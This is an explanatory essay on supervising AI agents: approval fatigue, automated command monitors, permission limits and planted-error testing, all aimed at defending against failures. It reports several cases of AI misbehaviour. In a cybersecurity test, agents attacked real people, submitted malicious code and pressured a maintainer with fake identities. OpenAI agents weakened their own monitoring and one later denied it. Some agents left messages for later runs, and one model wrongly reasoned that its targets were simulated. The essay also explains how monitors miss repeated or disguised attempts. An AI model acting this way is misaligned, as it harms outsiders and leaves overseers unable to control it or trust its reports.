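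The designers of a refinery can list its valves and what each one does. Telukunta and colleagues point out that engineers can likewise list the behaviour of ordinary automation in advance, so approving the program amounts to approving what it will do. But an agent that writes and runs its own code can do almost anything its permissions allow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that tests before release cannot cover every sequence of actions, so people also have to judge the agent's actions as it works.

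Agents may work much faster than people can read. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a researcher and dozens of agents had written in 11 days. It took about six billion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models produce. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens and no researcher steering them. If a token is three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 100,000 hours to read those two billion tokens. Nobody had to read them because a computer checked every step of the proof, but most work has no such check.

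An agent can also start other agents and give them tasks, which look like authorized instructions even if no person asked for them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with its own models. Agents worked together efficiently when one could treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but they had trouble dealing with each other as peers without a clear hierarchy. Martin's team had such a hierarchy, with one lead agent and 999 helpers.

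Finally, an agent may treat a safeguard as an obstacle to its task and, when blocked, try another route to the same goal. Ashby's theorem still holds, because it covers every row of the table however D chooses among them. But the usual calculations for layers of protection assume that trouble arises without regard to the defences, as the storm at Milford Haven did. Suppose a monitor misses 5 percent of harmful actions. If an agent makes ten different harmful attempts, and the monitor's chance of missing each one is independent, at least one gets through about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That chance may be higher if the agent learns from each refusal.

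### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the way companies design agents makes people worse at supervising them. They point out that a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug also has to decide whether each command it proposes is safe. To do this well, the programmer has to keep track of the agent's plan, its reasoning, the tools it uses and what they return. Because most requests are routine, users begin to approve them without paying close attention, which is called *approval fatigue*.

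Other effects may take months to appear. People who delegate their work practise it less, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators, and beginners may never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The last step in the argument is that developers may train agents by counting a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well. Tired users tend to approve fluent, confident summaries, so this training could favour summaries that are easy to approve over ones that reveal problems. Such summaries would make users even less careful.

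The evidence for these steps varies in strength. An experiment described below supports the claim that people lose attention within a session. The evidence for lasting harm to people's skills comes mostly from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early studies of tasks such as essay writing. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, pointing out that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer individual steps than beginners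 but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- friction at important moments, such as asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- fewer and better-chosen decisions, for example by reviewing a finished batch of changes together
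- measurements of how well overseers are doing, including whether they catch errors planted in the agent's work
- training, including regular practice without AI
- breaks, rotation and shared shifts
- roles for people who have the expertise to judge the work, gain nothing from approving it and earn rewards for careful review

Planted errors are the most informative of these measurements, because reviewers can work slowly and object often without catching mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse them. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder, so a company that competes on convenience has a reason to remove friction. Breaks and separate roles are more robust because they work even if overseers don't notice their judgement getting worse. The paper draws most of these ideas from earlier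 research and does not test them on people who supervise agents.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of commands if 99 percent were safe. But users rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

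For more direct evidence, Anthropic arranged a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, an automated monitor that checks commands before the agent runs them. The published totals give these results:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
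|---|---|---|
| **Monitor blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Monitor allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the commands and the monitor blocked 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate did not change.

The table also shows that adding the testers to the monitor would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the commands that got past the monitor were harder for people too. The testers blocked nearly 15 percent of the commands that the monitor caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed.

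Testers working on an artificial project had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer may be more careful with a company's real database. The testers who saw many requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using the study to justify a new default. But the gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

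Frequent permission requests also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. So without an automated monitor, there is often no check at all. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default.

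### From approving steps to reviewing results

Most periods of unattended work are short. An Anthropic study of Claude Code found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The 28.7-hour run in November shows that much longer runs are possible, but it was an experiment with a team of agents and isn't typical.

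The supervisor's job changes when agents run for longer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes three oversight practices: auditing work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a similar shift, in which people set the strategy and the agent carries it out. At the delivery-robot company Nuro, agents work on research overnight, and staff review the finished code changes in the morning.

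Review can then become the bottleneck. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. To review them all, reviewers need about 25 percent more time or have to spend about a fifth less time on each change.

It is less clear how much staff time has moved to supervision. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but this figure does not separate supervision from planning or working alongside the agent. A useful time study would record how long people spend waiting for an agent and reading and correcting its work, and compare this with the time they used to spend doing the work themselves.

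### Limits, monitors and people

In a common arrangement, agents have limited permissions, software checks their riskier actions, and a person reviews a few cases and any irreversible actions.

Limiting an agent's permissions leaves less for the other safeguards to catch. In Martin's experiment, each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. An agent there cannot send a company's files to a stranger unless the sandbox fails. However, somebody has to configure each new ability the agent needs, and allowing internet access for work that requires it weakens the isolation.

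Permissions can also depend on whether an action is reversible. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without a check, because people can inspect and undo the changes using the project's history. This is buffering in Ashby's sense, since a bad edit that people can easily undo needs no immediate response.

The automated monitor checks actions that the permissions don't already allow or block. Anthropic's version has two stages. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, and a slower check then reduces this to 0.4 percent. The slower check also increases the number of misses. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the fast filter missed 6.6 percent and the full system missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic says that replacing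 careful manual review with this monitor is "arguably a regression", though few users seem to review that carefully.

Delegation between agents needs its own checks. Auto mode checks a task at the handoff, while it is still clear that the first agent, not the user, chose it. It also checks the second agent's actions before the results are returned, in case something that agent read misled it.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. This limits the repeated attempts that make a persistent agent dangerous. If a monitor misses 5 percent of harmful actions, an agent has a 14 percent chance of getting at least one through in three independent attempts, and a 40 percent chance in ten.

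Sending people fewer cases can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less attentive with each request, and finds that the safest policy sends them only some of the cases. The Anthropic figures illustrate why. Suppose ten of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A person who reviews all 1,000, blocking 17 percent of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5 percent afterwards, will stop about 0.6 of the ten on average. A monitor that catches 89 percent of dangerous commands and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of safe ones will flag about 13. If the person reviews only those 13 and blocks 17 percent of the dangerous ones, they will stop about 1.5. They would probably do better, because most of the 13 are dangerous. If the monitor blocks all 13 itself, it will stop about nine dangerous commands and wrongly refuse about four safe ones, which the agent can usually work around.

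Human review is most valuable for irreversible actions, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. This advice is consistent with the poor results of its testers, who decided quickly in the middle of other work. A reviewer has a much easier task when shown one planned deletion, with a list of what it will remove and time to ask why.

### A stranger stops the malicious code

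In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to rely on an outside reviewer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations on the internet. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

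In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Several other layers were absent or weak. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. The sandbox still separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but no agent tried to break out of it, so the incident did not test that layer.

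The maintainer was in a better position than Anthropic's testers. Maintainers expect to judge code from strangers, can take their time and can refuse without delaying their own work. But the agent had aimed its fake identities at this review. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One maintainer's refusal under pressure doesn't show how often others would refuse.

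The runs were not entirely independent either. One agent left public messages for others working on the same test, and later agents found and used them. A safety calculation that treated the 122 runs as independent trials would not have accounted for this.

UK AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and tighter limits on internet access. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

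### When the monitor stops seeing

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring. One agent later denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe. Zorz (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the cause is still unknown.

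A monitor is not an independent safeguard if the agent can change it, and the agent's own account cannot establish whether the monitor still works. The agent should therefore not have permission to change the monitor's settings, and the monitor needs regular testing like any other safeguard.

Anthropic found a related weakness in its own monitor. In most of the misses it examined, the monitor correctly identified an action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up" may not mean that the agent can delete a colleague's work. An agent and its monitor can both misinterpret a request in this way, so it helps to have some fixed rules that do not depend on interpreting the user's words.

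Training can also hide problems from a monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. If developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Someone who counts only the mentions will then overestimate the improvement. The training loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear would also reward a model for hiding problems.

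A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it remains visible. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's reasoning would have judged these attacks too leniently.

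### Can AI monitors keep up with better agents?

One argument that AI monitors can extend human oversight is that they can review far more material than people can, without tiring. After discovering four incidents in which a misconfigured test had connected its models to the internet, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases. A person spending one minute on each transcript would have needed about 77 working years. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

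A monitor's task can also be easier than the agent's, because recognizing that a command will delete a database is easier than writing the program the agent is working on. Designers can also limit the agent's influence on the monitor. In auto mode, the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands. A second monitor can read the agent's reasoning separately, so that the two monitors rely on different evidence.

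Sceptics answer that agents will improve along with their monitors. A more capable agent may cause harm through steps that each look ordinary, or learn which problems its overseers rarely inspect. Related models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a monitor built from the agent's own model may miss the agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations and records help only people who can still evaluate them. If monitors handle nearly every case, the people who audit those monitors may have little practice at recognizing a bad action.

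Both arguments are plausible, and current results are not enough to show which is right. In Telukunta and colleagues' inequality, a monitor increases the engineered gain, but the agents' variety may also grow. The answer depends on how the monitor's miss rate changes from one generation of agents to the next.

Testers could measure whether AI monitors are keeping up with agents by planting harmful actions in realistic work, so that they know which actions a monitor should catch. Each new generation of agents would try to get such actions past the best monitor available at the time, with as many attempts as real agents have. The rate of false alarms would have to stay the same across generations, because a monitor can catch more harmful actions simply by blocking more harmless ones. If the share of harmful actions missed stayed level or fell over several generations, the monitors would be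 keeping up. If it rose, companies would have to restrict what agents may do or accept more risk.

Some tests already have part of this design. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions to test Anthropic's monitor. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret until the final test, so the improvement did not come only from tuning the monitor to known attacks. But the test compared two versions of the monitor on a fixed set of attacks and did not include agents that were improving too.

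In another evaluation, the testing company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But even without the extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the test gives little evidence of how much the monitor added. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model.

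Random audits of ordinary work cannot replace planted tests when serious failures are rare. If one in 10,000 of the actions that a monitor allows is harmful, reviewers have to examine about 30,000 allowed actions to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. The four incidents in Anthropic's transcripts are also too few to measure well how reliably a review catches such incidents, because a review that catches only half of them would still find all four one time in 16.

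Planted tests should also include careful human reviewers, to measure how many of the monitor's misses they catch. Anthropic's testers caught six of 116, but they were making quick decisions. If reviewers with enough time and the right expertise caught 60, human approval would still add substantial protection. If they also caught only six, it would add almost nothing, and safety would depend on the monitor and the agent's permissions.
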